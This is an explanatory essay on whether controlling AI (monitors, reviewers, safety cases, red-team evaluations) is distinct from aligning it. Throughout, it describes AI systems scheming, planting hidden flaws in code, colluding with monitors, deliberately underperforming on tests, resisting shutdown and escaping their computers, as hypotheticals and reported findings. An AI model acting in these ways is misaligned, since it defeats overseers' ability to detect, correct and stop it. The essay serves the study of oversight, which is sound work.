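# If AI controllers must themselves be intelligent, is AI control still distinct from AI alignment?

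## What AI control and AI alignment are, and why the difference is in doubt

AI alignment and AI control are two ways of keeping advanced AI from doing serious harm. Alignment means giving an AI aims that lead it to do what the people responsible for it intend. Control means arranging an AI's surroundings so that it cannot cause unacceptable harm even if it tries. An alignment researcher might change a model's training, while a control researcher might leave the model unchanged and instead change which systems it can reach, who checks its work and how quickly someone can shut it off.

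AI control and AI alignment both address the risk that training will not give AI models the aims their developers intended. *Handoff at Frontier AI Companies* (Pistillo, Mengesha and colleagues, 2026), a report from the evaluation group Apollo Research, says that the leading companies still lack a clear method for reliably producing those aims. Control is attractive because developers can use it without waiting for such a method. But the systems that watch and restrict AI models are increasingly AI models themselves, and someone has to explain why they should be trusted.

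### A property of the model and a property of the set-up

*Assessing the Empirical Evidence for Loss of Control from Agentic General-Purpose AI* (Uuk, Koivula and colleagues, 2026) adopts a definition under which a system is aligned to a party if it pursues the objectives that party intends it to pursue. Alignment is therefore always relative to a party. A model that refuses a user's request because its developer trained it to refuse is aligned with the developer but not, in that instance, with the user.

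Under the definition, an aligned AI need not be morally perfect, and honest mistakes do not count as misalignment. *An Approach to Technical AGI Safety and Security* (Shah, Irpan and colleagues, 2025), Google DeepMind's safety plan, gives the example of an AI that runs a power grid and burns out a transmission line because it did not know the line needed maintenance. The plan classes this as a mistake and defines misalignment as an AI knowingly causing harm against its developer's intent.

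Control is a property of a model and its surroundings together, so whether a model is controlled depends on where it runs, what permissions it has, and who or what is watching it. Suppose a company runs a model on an isolated machine, and a person reads every output before anyone acts on it. The next day, the company gives the same model the passwords to its servers and stops having anyone read the outputs. The model was under control on the first day and no longer is, even though the model itself has not changed.

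Google DeepMind's plan, described by Shah and colleagues, follows this division. The first line of defence is inside the model: training meant to give it the right aims. The second is around the model and is meant to limit the damage if the first fails. It uses an approach from computer security, treating the AI as an untrusted insider, much as a bank treats an employee who has keys and might be a thief.

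Because alignment and control are properties of different things, a model can have either one without the other. The essay *Separating the “control problem” from the “alignment problem”* illustrates this with parents and children. A child addicted to drugs, whose parents have forced them into rehab and monitor them constantly, is misaligned but controlled. A child who has turned out as the parents hoped, and who has a separate home and bank account, is aligned but uncontrolled. An AI system like the second child would have good aims but no monitor or off-switch. People might do very well alongside such a system, but they would have no remedy if it made a bad mistake.

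Uuk and colleagues appear to deny that this last case is possible, since they hold that alignment with the developer is sufficient for control. The disagreement is mostly about what "control" means. They say that developers lose control when they can no longer reliably predict or steer a system, and a perfectly aligned system would let developers steer it. If control instead means safeguards placed around a model, an aligned model without them is uncontrolled, however well it behaves. Real models are also not perfectly aligned. *Position* (2026), a paper on whether people can stop AI agents once they are running, reports that agents with safety training still sometimes fail to stop when told to.

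More importantly here, Uuk and colleagues also say that alignment is not necessary for control, because sufficient safety measures might contain an unaligned system. They add in a footnote that what counts as sufficient depends on how capable the system is, and that researchers dispute whether any measures would suffice for a highly capable one.

### From Bostrom's two methods to Carlsmith's

The distinction is older than its current names. In *Superintelligence* (2014), the philosopher Nick Bostrom considered how people might survive creating an AI far more intelligent than they are. He called this whole task the "control problem", including the part that researchers now call alignment, so older writing on "control" often covers both control and alignment.

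*Superintelligence 13*, a reading group's summary of the relevant chapter, explains how Bostrom arrives at his two methods. The sponsor of an AI project cannot be certain that the developers will do as they were asked, and the developers face the same problem with the AI. Bostrom does not think the developers can solve this problem by observing the AI's behavior, so they must either limit what the AI can do or shape its goals.

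He calls the first of these capability control. Developers can box the AI by minimizing its contact with the outside world, or stunt it, for example by withholding information. They can also set tripwires, which are hidden tests that shut the system down if they detect dangerous behavior, or arrange incentives so that the AI benefits from cooperating.

The second is motivation selection. *Bostrom on Superintelligence (6)* (Danaher, 2014) describes its four forms. Direct specification writes the desired rules into the AI, as in Isaac Asimov's laws of robotics. Indirect normativity gives the AI a procedure for working out the right standards for itself. Augmentation starts with a mind that already has good motives, such as a human one, and makes it more intelligent. Domesticity gives the AI modest, small-scale aims.

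Two of these methods are close to the border between control and alignment. Incentives are part of the AI's environment, but they work only on an AI that wants what they offer. A domesticated AI may behave exactly like a boxed one, answering questions and doing nothing else, but it does so because of its own motivation. Danaher points out that the AI's idea of a small and harmless effect must then agree with ours, and that getting it to agree is an alignment problem.

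The philosopher Joe Carlsmith draws a line that handles such cases better. In the second essay of his series *How do we solve the alignment problem?*, he distinguishes motivation control, which shapes what an AI wants, from option control, which shapes the options it has. An AI's options depend on its capabilities and its environment, so Bostrom's boxing and stunting both count as option control. Carlsmith says that an AI has "gone rogue" when it seeks power in ways that neither its user nor its designer intended, for instance by resisting shutdown or escaping from the computers it runs on. An AI has reason to go rogue when its best rogue option looks better to it than its best non-rogue option.

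Carlsmith's own example is an employee who wonders whether to steal from her company by hacking the payment system. Some invented numbers show how the parts fit together. Say that a successful theft is worth 100 to her, getting caught is worth −50, and going on with her job is worth 10. If her chance of success is *p*, the theft is worth

100*p* − 50(1 − *p*)

and this exceeds 10 only when *p* is above 0.4. The company can improve its security until *p* drops below that. It can also pay her better: if the job is worth 40 to her, she needs a chance above 0.6. Both of these are option control. Or she may have grown up with a strong distaste for stealing. If the act itself costs her 60, whether or not anyone catches her, she needs a chance above 0.8, and that is the work of motivation. Carlsmith observes that societies hold down crime with both methods at once, by making it hard to get away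 with and by teaching children that it is wrong.

The same arithmetic shows a limit of deterrence. Suppose another employee rates getting caught at 10, the same as keeping the job. Any chance of success then makes the theft worth trying. Security that deters the first employee will not deter this one, so a company that knows nothing about its employees' motives can rely only on making the theft almost impossible. Carlsmith thinks that writers on alignment have focused too much on the two extremes, where either the AI's motives are so good that its options do not matter or its options are so limited that its motives do not matter, and too little on the mixtures in between.

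### Scheming, trust and collusion

AI control as a research field stands close to the second extreme. Its aim, in the words of its own proponents as quoted at the start of John Wentworth's essay *The Case Against AI Control Research*, is that AI companies should have safety measures that rule out unacceptable harm "even if the AIs are misaligned and intentionally try to subvert" them. The proponents limit the ambition in two ways. They have in mind "early transformatively useful AIs", the first systems able to change the world a great deal, and they think companies could meet the standard for these with "no fundamental research breakthroughs". (Wentworth quotes them in order to disagree, since he expects most of the danger to come from later and stronger AI.)

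"Intentionally" in that statement refers to scheming, in which an AI hides its aims so that it can pursue them later against its overseers' wishes. A scheming model is harder to deal with than one that misbehaves openly, because it behaves well whenever it thinks someone is watching. Its good conduct in a test is therefore weak evidence of what it will do elsewhere.

How often models scheme is uncertain. *Assurance of Frontier AI Built for National Security* (2025) cites several experiments in which models schemed after researchers gave them a bad goal and told them about their situation. It also cites preliminary evidence that models given no such goal schemed. Uuk and colleagues graded 19 studies of dangerous properties in models released up to mid-2025. They judged the evidence for strategic deception "weakly plausible", partly because the test situations were artificial and the models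 may have been following a pattern in the prompt.

However, the case for control holds even if scheming is rare, as long as developers cannot rule it out. More recent evidence suggests that ruling it out is difficult. Pistillo and colleagues report that standard alignment tests have failed to distinguish ordinary commercial models from models that researchers had deliberately trained to be misaligned.

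Control researchers therefore sort models by what people can reasonably assume about them. They call a model trusted if people can assume it is not secretly working against its overseers, and untrusted otherwise. Carlsmith adopts these terms in his seventh essay. His standard example of something trusted is human labour or an AI as weak as GPT-4, a model from 2023, and his standard example of something untrusted is a second copy of the AI that needs watching.

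A "trusted" model is not necessarily an aligned one. People may trust a model only because it is too weak to deceive anyone for long, whatever its aims are. They call a model "untrusted" when they are unsure of its aims, so it may be entirely well-meaning.

Trust becomes pressing once AIs watch other AIs. A controller, also called an overseer, monitor or guard in the literature, is any system that watches, restricts or stops an AI. Carlsmith draws a comparison with a prison, where bars and guards hold the prisoner in different ways. Unlike bars, guards can be bribed. Similarly, a controller that is itself an untrusted AI may collude, meaning it cooperates with the AI it should be controlling against the people who rely on it. For example, it might approve work it knows to be harmful. The two AIs would not necessarily need to exchange a message, since two copies of one model might each work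 out what the other would do.

People could avoid this danger by doing all the supervision themselves, but Shah and colleagues do not expect people to remain able to do so. Supervision gets harder as the capability gap between the supervisor and the supervised system widens, so their plan uses other AI to help oversee sufficiently powerful AI. Carlsmith similarly thinks that a superintelligence, an AI vastly better than people at every mental task, could find strategies that no person would recognise, and that blocking them would require superhuman help.

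### One AI that writes and another that reads

Software development already works partly this way. According to Pistillo and colleagues, Anthropic's model Claude wrote more than 90% of the code merged into the company's codebase as of November 2026, and in August about 30,000 AI agents were working there on research and engineering at any one time. Other AI models monitor the agents and flag roughly 100,000 records of their activity a week, of which people review about 50. Pistillo and colleagues estimate that people review roughly one in a million of all records, or fewer.

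The example throughout this report is a simplified version of this arrangement. A company uses an AI, the writer, to produce the software its business runs on. The writer produces far more code than the staff could check line by line, and some of it is too intricate for them to follow. So the company has a second AI, the reviewer, read every change before it takes effect. The reviewer can block any change.

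Now suppose that the writer is scheming. It aims to plant a flaw in the software that looks like an ordinary mistake but would later give it access to machines it is not supposed to reach. In the language of control, the reviewer is part of the writer's surroundings. If the reviewer catches the flaw, the writer's bad aims do no damage, and the company has kept a misaligned model under control without having to discover or change those aims.

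But the company now also depends heavily on the reviewer. If the reviewer is much less capable than the writer, it may miss the flaw in the code. If it is about as capable, perhaps because it is another copy of the same model, it may see the flaw and let it through anyway. The company could have a third AI check the reviewer, but it would then have the same worry about the third AI.

Some definitions of control already constrain the reviewer's aims. In *Reframing AI Loss of Control*, Chin, Chiodo and colleagues (2026) complain that people who write about losing control seldom say what control is. Their own definition is the ability to set attainable goals and reliably achieve them. This requires a working cycle of sensing, deciding and intervening, enough capacity to cope with obstacles, and subsystems whose goals are sufficiently aligned with those of the whole.

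This is control in the wide sense of the company controlling its own affairs, and the reviewer is clearly one of the subsystems. The definition leaves open how much alignment is "sufficient" for a subsystem that only reads code and says yes or no. Some people think the reviewer would have to be fully aligned, in which case the company needs its second AI to have the alignment it hoped not to need in its first. Others think much less would be enough. The company doesn't need to know anything about what the writer wants, but it has no reason to rely on the reviewer's verdicts unless it knows something about the reviewer.

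## The view that controlling advanced AI presupposes aligning it

The worry about the company's reviewer applies to any AI that controls another AI. Stated generally, it becomes an argument that control of advanced AI cannot do without alignment:

1. If an AI can use strategies that people would not recognise, its controller must be about as able as it is in the relevant tasks.
2. A controller that able could defeat its own purpose if it had other aims.
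3. So the controller is adequate only if it will not do so.
4. Assurance that it will not comes either from its motives or from a further controller, to which steps 1 to 3 apply again.
5. So control of advanced AI rests on the alignment of some advanced AI.

In the software example, the reviewer is the controller, and a third AI that checked the reviewer's verdicts would be the further controller in step 4. Wherever the company stops adding AIs, it relies on the motives of the last one.

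### Why people could not do the controlling themselves

The best support for step 1 is what Carlsmith calls the problem of superhuman strategies. These are ways of seeking power that people either could not have thought of or could not recognise as harmful while the AI was carrying them out. People cannot block the first kind in advance, and they cannot catch the AI in the act of carrying out the second. Carlsmith thinks this is the main reason writers on alignment have long doubted that anyone could contain a superintelligence.

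Blocking a strategy in advance is usually harder than recognising it. Carlsmith illustrates this with two equally skilled robbers, one who has to steal a painting from a museum and one who has to protect it. The defender could have thought of any one of the possible thefts, but there are far too many to block, and most look innocent until it is too late. So equal ability may not be enough for someone who has to close every route beforehand. A guard who only has to recognise a theft in progress has an easier job. The reviewer is in the guard's position because it only has to recognise the flaw in front of it, rather than list every flaw the writer might plant.

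For this reason, "about as able" may overstate what a controller needs. Carlsmith makes the more cautious claim that the superhuman help people would need could come from many weaker or more specialised AIs working together, perhaps with people among them. On this reading, step 1 is about the controlling group as a whole, and no single member has to match the AI under control.

The argument applies only when an AI has some harmful strategy that people cannot detect. Until then, people can be the controllers. An AI can reach that point without being superintelligent. AI abilities are uneven, so a model that is worse than people at many things might still write code that nobody can follow. Step 1 would then apply to the model's code but not to, say, its emails to customers, which staff can read and judge.

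### What Ashby's law requires of a controller

Step 1 may also seem to follow from a theorem, the law of requisite variety, which W. Ross Ashby set out in *An Introduction to Cybernetics* (1956). The law limits what any regulator can do, from a thermostat to a brain. "Variety" means the number of distinct possibilities in a set.

Ashby derives the law from a two-player game played on a table with *r* rows and *c* columns. One player, the source of disturbances, picks a row. The other, the regulator, sees that row and picks a column. The outcome is the entry where the two meet. The regulator wants as few different outcomes as possible, and ideally the same good one every time.

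The law holds on the condition that no outcome appears twice in the same column. In other words, if the regulator always gave the same response, every disturbance would lead to a different outcome. Any given outcome then appears at most *c* times in the whole table, once per column, so it can take care of at most *c* rows. To deal with all *r* rows, the regulator must put up with at least *r*/*c* different outcomes. With nine disturbances and three responses, at least three outcomes get through, and a regulator that wants only one outcome needs at least nine responses. If *V* stands for the logarithm of the number of possibilities, the law becomes

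*V*(outcomes) ≥ *V*(disturbances) − *V*(responses)

This is not equivalent to the rule that a controller needs at least as much variety as the thing it controls, and "variety" does not mean "intelligence", so step 1 does not follow from it.

Heylighen and Joslyn point out in Principia Cybernetica Web's *The Law of Requisite Variety* that the shortened rule is false in general because it ignores buffering, the absorption of disturbances without any particular response to them. *An Introduction to Cybernetics* already allows for this. If the same outcome can appear up to *k* times in a column, the minimum falls from *r*/*c* to *r*/(*kc*). Ashby contrasts a tortoise, whose shell reduces all sorts of blows and bites to almost nothing without a specific response to each, with a fencer without armour, who has to watch each thrust and answer it with the right parry.

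The reviewer's power to block changes works like the shell. Blocking leaves the software as it was, whichever change the writer submitted, so the reviewer could keep out every flaw by blocking everything. If the writer could submit any of a million changes, the shortened rule would wrongly imply that the reviewer cannot keep the software safe, because it has only two responses, allow and block. But the same outcome fills the whole "block" column, so *k* is a million and the minimum number of outcomes drops to one half, which is no restriction.

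That would be useless to a company that needs new software. The reviewer may need a deep understanding of the code to choose the right one of its two responses to each change. The law concerns only the number of responses, not how hard it is to choose between them. A device that picked at random from a million responses would have enormous variety and no intelligence. Conversely, Principia Cybernetica Web gives the example of a bacterium that can only increase or decrease its movement, yet finds food and avoids poisons in a complicated environment. Ashby himself did not equate variety with intelligence. He suggested that intellectual power might be the "power of appropriate selection", the ability to pick the right answer from the possible ones.

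The law does support a weaker version of step 1. A controller must respond differently to cases that call for different responses, so it must be able to tell those cases apart. A reviewer that cannot tell a flawed change from a sound one will either let both through or block both. But this requirement doesn't determine how capable the reviewer must be, so step 1 has to rest on Carlsmith's reasoning about superhuman strategies.

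Ashby was also optimistic about building controllers that surpass their makers. Twenty men might be unable to keep 2,000 rooms at a constant temperature and humidity by hand, but able to do so by building and maintaining air conditioners. A regulator can have more capacity than its maker because it also takes in information from elsewhere, such as the temperature of each room. The law therefore allows people to build a controller more capable than themselves. But an AI reviewer, unlike an air conditioner, might have its own plans for the software it reviews.

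### From the controller's ability to its motives

According to step 2, a controller that can do its job could also betray it. A reviewer that understands enough to find a flaw also understands which flaw to let through, and it needs only the power to approve work to do harm. Carlsmith mentions a similar case, in which people ask an AI to find the weak points in their defences and it deliberately leaves some of them open. A reviewer with an unusual aim, such as a private taste for elegant code, might still do its job perfectly well. The danger comes from aims that conflict with the job, and the company may not know which aims its reviewer has.

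Step 3 concerns only what the controller will do. Step 4 introduces motives and allows just two sources of assurance, and critics can reasonably ask whether there are others. People might trust a controller because it is too weak to deceive them, use one that has no aims, such as a program that checks mathematical proofs, or set up incentives that reward honesty. Defenders can answer that step 1 rules out weak controllers, that proof checkers handle only a small part of the work, and that incentives require someone who can tell whether the controller was honest.

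If a controller's reliability can come only from its motives or from further controllers, a regress follows. Carlsmith describes how it would arise with a superintelligence. People cannot recognise its strategies, so they want other AIs to help watch it. If they don't trust those AIs, they also have to prevent them from colluding with the superintelligence, which may have ways of colluding that people cannot recognise either. They then need superhuman help to guard against collusion, which is the kind of help they lacked in the first place.

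Mathematicians have long faced a similar regress. In *Verifier Theory and Unverifiability* (2016), the computer scientist Roman Yampolskiy observes that a proof is only as trustworthy as its verifier, which must itself be verified, and so on without end. Further checks make an error less likely but never impossible. The last verifier is usually a person, and nobody knows how to verify a person's inner workings. People accept proofs anyway, so a regress does not always rule out trust. It is more serious with advanced AI because, if step 1 is right, the person at the end of the chain cannot judge the work.

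*What Lies Beyond Perception* (2026) explains why a longer chain would not help. The paper describes each agent by the distinctions it can draw between situations. If there are finitely many situations, a series of evaluators that each draw finer distinctions than the last must eventually end. The difficulty is "not length but grounding": no agent lower in the series can establish that another has reached the top. An agent can rule out a supervisor that draws coarser distinctions than it does, but it can confirm that a supervisor draws finer ones only if the supervisor chooses to respond differently to two things that look the same to the agent. Suppose the company's staff give the reviewer two programs that look equally sound to them. If it objects to only one, they learn that it draws a distinction they do not. If it approves both, they cannot tell whether both are sound, whether it missed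 a flaw, or whether it saw one and did not report it.

*The Unverifiability of Artificial General Intelligence (AGI) Alignment, Static and Dynamic* (Gumbau Mezquita, 2026) goes further and offers a proof that the regress never ends. The proof concerns a tower of supervisors, each of which checks the one below. If a supervisor is weaker than the AI it checks, the AI could make some change to itself that violates the safety requirement and that the supervisor can't detect. A supervisor strong enough to avoid this is itself a general AI that can rewrite itself. No algorithm can determine, for all such AIs, whether they will still supervise correctly after their next rewrite. A finite tower therefore always has an uncertified supervisor at the top, and adding another above it leaves the new one uncertified.

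The proof assumes AIs that are free to rewrite themselves in any way a computer can carry out, but the company's reviewer doesn't need that freedom. It can stay the same until the company replaces it, and Gumbau Mezquita accepts that a fixed system can in principle be certified at a given moment, though perhaps not in a practical amount of time. Even if the reviewer has a blind spot, the writer may not find it. Gumbau Mezquita adds that the result doesn't mean self-modifying systems are actually unsafe. It rules out a general and permanent guarantee of safety, but a company that relies on control usually requires only that serious harm be unlikely enough.

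Alignment also faces a regress, because the company has to evaluate the reviewer's behaviour to learn whether it has the right motives. If the reviewer is more capable than the staff, they may be unable to tell good behaviour from bad. Carlsmith considers this problem closely related to recognising an AI's harmful strategies and expects similar tools to help with both. Even if the argument succeeds and the last controller in the chain must have suitable motives, the company may still have no way of finding out whether it does. It therefore does not follow that alignment offers a firm foundation that control lacks.

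### Two earlier statements of the argument

Parts of this argument are at least a decade old. *Responses to catastrophic AGI risk* (Sotala and Yampolskiy, 2015) surveys proposals for dealing with artificial general intelligence (AGI), AI that performs at or above the human level in a wide variety of domains. Some of these proposals would make AGIs members of society, subject to its laws and norms. Sotala and Yampolskiy object that some AGIs may never adopt cooperative values, however intelligent they are and whatever society they live in, so society would need strong enforcement to stop them from gaining power. Even if AI advanced slowly, AGIs would eventually become too powerful for people and narrow AIs to restrain alone. Some of the enforcers would therefore have to be AGIs, and people would first need to know how to create AGIs with the right values.

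This covers most of the five steps, with police in place of a code reviewer. Sotala and Yampolskiy think it is better, for now, for researchers to work on creating safe AGIs. Making AGIs part of society requires safe AGIs, and the right design for a safe AGI might lead to a good outcome even if AI advanced too suddenly for society to adapt. They still count confinement, an outside restraint, among the most promising approaches for the medium term.

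The economist Gans (2017), in *Self-Regulating Artificial General Intelligence*, reached a similar point from a well-known thought experiment of Bostrom's. An AI has the single goal of making as many paperclips as possible, and it takes over all the world's resources to do so. Gans models an economy in which the stronger of two agents can simply take what the weaker one has. Someone who switches on an AI has a control problem if three conditions hold:

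- The AI's interests differ from those of whoever switched it on.
- It wants more resources than it could get from agents no stronger than that person.
- It is more powerful than that person.

None of these conditions requires a human to switch on the AI. An AI that switches on a stronger AI with different interests also faces a control problem.

Gans finds this partly reassuring, because the control problem that makes advanced AI dangerous to people would also deter an AI from making itself more dangerous. In the model, the paperclip AI starts out with no power to take things from others. Gans assumes that an AI can improve itself only by creating other AIs with specialised goals, so to gain power it would have to create an AI that specialises in gaining power. That AI would be stronger than its creator and would use every resource to become stronger still, leaving nothing for paperclips.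 A paperclip AI that foresaw this would not create the specialist, because it would rather make some paperclips than none. It would instead create AIs that do research, which cannot take anything from it and would refuse to create a power-seeking AI for the same reason. The paperclip AI would then have to get its resources by trade, which leaves people no worse off.

This reassurance assumes that an AI improves itself by creating a separate AI. If an AI could make itself stronger and keep its original goals, it would have no successor to fear, and the danger would return. Gans leaves open whether an AI could do that and urges researchers to study it. The AI could also try to give its successor exactly the aims it wanted, but Gans doubts that this would work. A successor built to gather resources and hand them over could never be certain that it had finished, so it would have a reason to keep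 going instead of switching itself off. The reassurance therefore holds only as long as alignment is hard for AIs too. An AI that learned to align its successors before people learned to align AIs could safely build powerful helpers for its own purposes.

Gans's point that the problem is the same whoever creates the controller applies to the software company. The company might ask a very capable AI to choose or build the reviewer, but that AI would have the same difficulty making sure the reviewer did what the AI wanted. Under Gans's conditions, the reviewer also differs from the paperclip AI. It may understand code far better than the staff do, but it can only allow or block changes, so it cannot seize anything by itself and becomes dangerous only by letting through what the writer has planted.

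### Dependence, identity and redundancy

Even if all five steps are right, they support only the claim that control depends on some alignment. It does not follow that control is the same thing as alignment, or that control adds nothing once there is alignment.

The steps establish only that some AI in the controlling arrangement must have motives that keep it from betraying its task. A reviewer that cared about nothing but reporting flaws accurately would meet this requirement. The same AI might be a disaster if put in charge of the company's finances, because it would not care how the company wanted its money spent. So "alignment" in step 5 may mean something much narrower than the alignment people would want in an AI with wide powers.

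Much of the appeal of the claim that control and alignment are the same thing comes from loose terminology. *On Controllability of AI* (Yampolskiy, 2020) collects dozens of published definitions of the control problem and related terms. In one, AI control means ensuring that AI systems try to do the right thing, which most researchers would now call alignment. In another, it means people's ability to keep or regain control of a situation involving an AI. Yampolskiy himself defines the problem as how humanity can remain safely in control while benefiting from a superior intelligence. If "control" is defined this broadly, aligning an AI is one way of controlling it, and it is no surprise that control requires alignment.

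If control means safeguards around a model, it is clearly different from alignment. When an aligned AI reviewer stops a scheming AI writer, the reviewer's alignment has produced control over the writer, but the writer's aims are as bad as before.

The reviewer could also fail despite being perfectly aligned. A change might take effect before it finishes reading, the flaw might be too subtle for it to notice, or the staff might ignore its warnings. In Chin and colleagues' account of control, sufficiently aligned subsystems are only one of four requirements, so aligning the reviewer leaves three to be met.

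The claim of redundancy assumes that whatever makes the controller trustworthy would work equally well on the AI under control, a premise that is not among the five steps. On this view, if the company knows how to align its reviewer, it should align the writer in the same way and do without a reviewer.

This view is most convincing when the reviewer is another copy of the writer, because any good reason to trust the model as a reviewer is then nearly as good a reason to trust it as a writer. Suppose, for illustration, that each model has a 10% chance of having harmful aims, and that a reviewer with good aims catches every flaw. If the reviewer is a different model whose aims are independent of the writer's, the chance that both have harmful aims is 1%, so the reviewer cuts the risk by a factor of ten. If the two are copies with the same aims, the chance is still 10%, and the reviewer provides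 no protection against scheming. Most real pairs of models would fall in between, since different models often have similar training and may end up with the same faults.

The premise is weaker when the two AIs differ. Reviewing is a narrower job than writing, so it may be easier to establish that an AI will do it faithfully. A trustworthy AI might also be too slow or expensive to write all the company's software. Carlsmith notes that trusted help need not be competitive with the AIs it oversees, and that even occasional access to expensive but trusted superintelligent labour would be a significant advantage. Such a company would have an aligned AI but still need control, because the AI it could trust would not be doing most of the work.

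Carlsmith accepts that controlling advanced AI depends on aligning some AIs, but he doesn't think this makes control redundant. He recommends pursuing motivation control and option control as fully as possible, so that each can protect people if the other fails. But he expects option control to become harder as AIs grow more capable. He thinks using it to restrain a superintelligence would mostly depend on trusted superhuman help, which people would get by first succeeding at motivation control in earlier systems. He therefore wants heavy reliance on option control to be temporary, and wants people to use the AIs it keeps safe to help develop a mature science of motivation control before anyone builds a superintelligence.

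## The view that control remains a separate and easier task

People who work on AI control can accept much of the five-step argument. They do not expect safeguards to contain a superintelligence, and they agree that very capable controllers would need good motives. But they think a company can control earlier, less capable AIs without first solving alignment.

Like Google DeepMind's plan, *The case for ensuring that powerful AIs are controlled*, from Redwood Research, which helped found the field, recommends treating the AI like an employee who might steal. A scheming AI could then cause a catastrophe only if its developer had failed at both alignment and control.

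The view draws on four claims: people can trust a controller because it is weak, an AI's abilities are easier to test than its motives, a controller's job is narrow, and control only has to work for some AIs and for a while.

### Trusting a controller because it is weak

To scheme, an AI has to understand that people are watching it, work out what they want to see, and keep up the act until it has a real opportunity. A model that cannot do these things cannot scheme, whatever its aims are. Redwood Research says that, without a fundamental breakthrough, developers can confidently rule out scheming only on the basis that a model lacks these abilities.

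If that is right, the software company has a source of assurance that step 4 of the argument leaves out. It could use an old model as its reviewer without examining the model's goals.

A reviewer's weakness is a reason to trust only that it isn't scheming. A weak reviewer can still make mistakes or be tricked, for example by a code comment claiming that an odd-looking line is harmless. The larger problem is that as the model writing the code becomes more capable, the reviewer must too, which makes it harder to trust the reviewer on the grounds that it is too weak to scheme.

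To illustrate how this happens with invented numbers, suppose that a model can scheme only if it scores at least 50 on a single scale of ability, and that a reviewer needs at least 60% of the writer's score to catch the flaws the writer plants.

| Writer's ability | What the writer can do | Ability the reviewer needs | Is the reviewer too weak to scheme? |
|---|---|---|---|
| 60 | Hide a flaw that a careful programmer would find | 36 | Yes |
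| 80 | Spread a flaw over several changes that each look harmless | 48 | Only just |
| 100 | Write code that no human expert can follow | 60 | No |

The company can comfortably control the weakest of these writers, because a reviewer that clearly can't scheme is good enough to catch its scheming. To catch the middle writer, a reviewer has to keep many changes in mind and work out their combined effect, which is close to the planning a schemer needs. The company could still trust that reviewer, but only if its tests of the reviewer were very precise. Any reviewer good enough to catch the strongest writer might also be scheming, so the company needs a reason to trust it other than an inability to scheme.

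In general, if a model needs ability *d* to scheme and a reviewer needs a fraction *f* of the writer's ability, a reviewer too weak to scheme can check writers with ability up to *d*/*f*. Here that is 50/0.6, or about 83. Writers below 50 cannot scheme, so trusting a reviewer because it cannot scheme is useful for writers between 50 and 83. If *f* were 0.3, the upper limit would be about 167. The size of this range therefore depends heavily on *f*, which researchers have begun to measure.

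No single scale measures ability. Reading code and planning a deception are different skills, so a developer might train a model that is excellent at reading code but hopeless at deception, for instance by teaching it a lot about software and very little about its own situation. That would let a weak reviewer handle stronger writers than the table suggests. I would not expect the two skills to be completely independent, though.

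A reviewer looking for hidden flaws has to think about how a schemer would hide them, which takes much of the same knowledge as scheming.

Current practice has already moved away from weak controllers. In *How AI systems are becoming harder to monitor* (2026), the AI Security Institute (AISI), a UK government research body, says it is typical to use one frontier AI, meaning one of the most capable of its time, to monitor another. Nobody can trust such a monitor on the ground that it is too weak to scheme. Taylor, Goldowsky-Dill and colleagues, also at AISI, report in *Evidence & Trends in AI Monitorability* (2026) that frontier models are becoming harder to oversee, in some respects faster than they had expected. This weakens the case for weak controllers more than it weakens the other three claims, because a weak controller can keep up with a stronger AI only if the AI's conduct is fairly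 easy to read. As that conduct gets harder to read, *f* rises and a weak reviewer can handle a smaller range of writers.

### Testing what an AI can do and what it wants

*Safety Cases* (Clymer, Gabrieli and colleagues, 2024) describes four kinds of argument that developers can make to show that an AI is safe. They can argue that the AI could not cause a catastrophe in any realistic setting (inability), that it could not do so given the safeguards around it (control), that it could but won't (trustworthiness), or that credible AI advisers judge it safe (deference).

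In a control argument, developers assume that the AI will follow the best harmful strategy it has, whatever its actual motives. They test whether that strategy would work by appointing a red team to attack the safeguards. The team looks for the best attacks and trains the AI to carry them out. If these attacks fail, the AI's own attempts would presumably have failed too.

A trustworthiness argument has to show that an AI's good behaviour in tests will continue in use. Clymer and colleagues point out that conditions in use may differ from those in tests, and that a rare input may trigger behaviour that the tests did not reveal. The AI might also be scheming, and they expect that ruling this out will require fundamental research advances.

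Good behaviour in a test does little to rule out scheming. Suppose the company thinks there is a 10% chance that its writer is scheming, and then watches it do 1,000 harmless tasks. An honest writer would do them all properly. A scheming writer might have a 99% chance of doing the same, because it suspects a test. If all the work is sound, the company should lower its estimate only to about 9.9%.

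A test of the reviewer is much more informative. The staff train the writer to plant flaws, and since they know which changes contain one, they can count how many the reviewer catches. They don't need to judge whether the writer would plant flaws without that training.

Models often suspect that they are being tested, though this does not necessarily mean they are scheming. Exame's *IA escreve justificativas falsas para as próprias respostas* (2026) describes a study in which OpenAI counted how often six models wrote that they might be under evaluation. Depending on the model, they did so in 57% to 83.7% of attempts at one test, compared with 4.6% to 23.5% of the real sessions examined from Codex, OpenAI's coding tool.

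Models can also spoil tests of ability by deliberately doing badly. By January 2026, AISI had found that models could sometimes underperform when prompted to, but had found no evidence that they tried to do so spontaneously, according to the law firm CMS's *Are AI models deliberately underperforming to evade control?*. Later that year, OpenAI found examples of strategic underperformance in its tests of GPT-6 Astra, according to Financial Express' *AI can explain how it ‘thinks’*.

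Developers have some defences. They can train a model on the task instead of just asking it to try. Carlsmith suggests in *Controlling the options AIs can pursue* that they could also predict a model's abilities from its training data and its performance on other tasks. A score far below the prediction would be a warning.

Redwood Research argues that the red team also has advantages over a scheming AI. The team can take its time, use other AIs to help, and try again after a failure, while an AI that fails may give itself away. Even so, Redwood Research thinks that if a control test puts the chance of catastrophe from scheming AIs below 1%, the real figure is probably more like 5% to 20%.

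*Safety cases for frontier AI* (2024) draws the line between easy and hard evidence in a different place. It describes inability arguments as relatively well established, but says that control arguments, like trustworthiness and deference arguments, do not yet have well-established methods. On this account, it is fairly easy to show that an AI can't do something dangerous at all, but showing that a particular set of safeguards would stop it is harder and less familiar.

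### How much safety does control add?

The alignment researcher Jan Leike develops this doubt in his essay *Should we control AI instead of aligning it?* He considers two reasons for control. It might let developers use models that are too poorly aligned to use otherwise, or it might be an extra safeguard in case a model is less aligned than they think. Leike accepts the second reason because monitors are cheap and have almost no downside. He doubts the first because a developer who relies on control needs to know how much safety it adds.

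Testing whether a model can get past a safeguard depends on elicitation, or drawing out the model's full abilities. Leike grants that a red team doesn't have to get the model to do its best if it can estimate how good that best would be, and that getting past a safeguard is easier to score than, say, research. But he does not see how the team would know that it had tried hard enough.

The software company could run into this problem without noticing. Suppose the reviewer learned from examples that staff had labelled, so it misses the kinds of flaw that people miss. The red team are also people, so they may never think of those flaws, or may fail to get the writer to attempt them. The reviewer would then catch everything in the test, but a scheming writer that knew more about code than the staff could find those flaws on its own.

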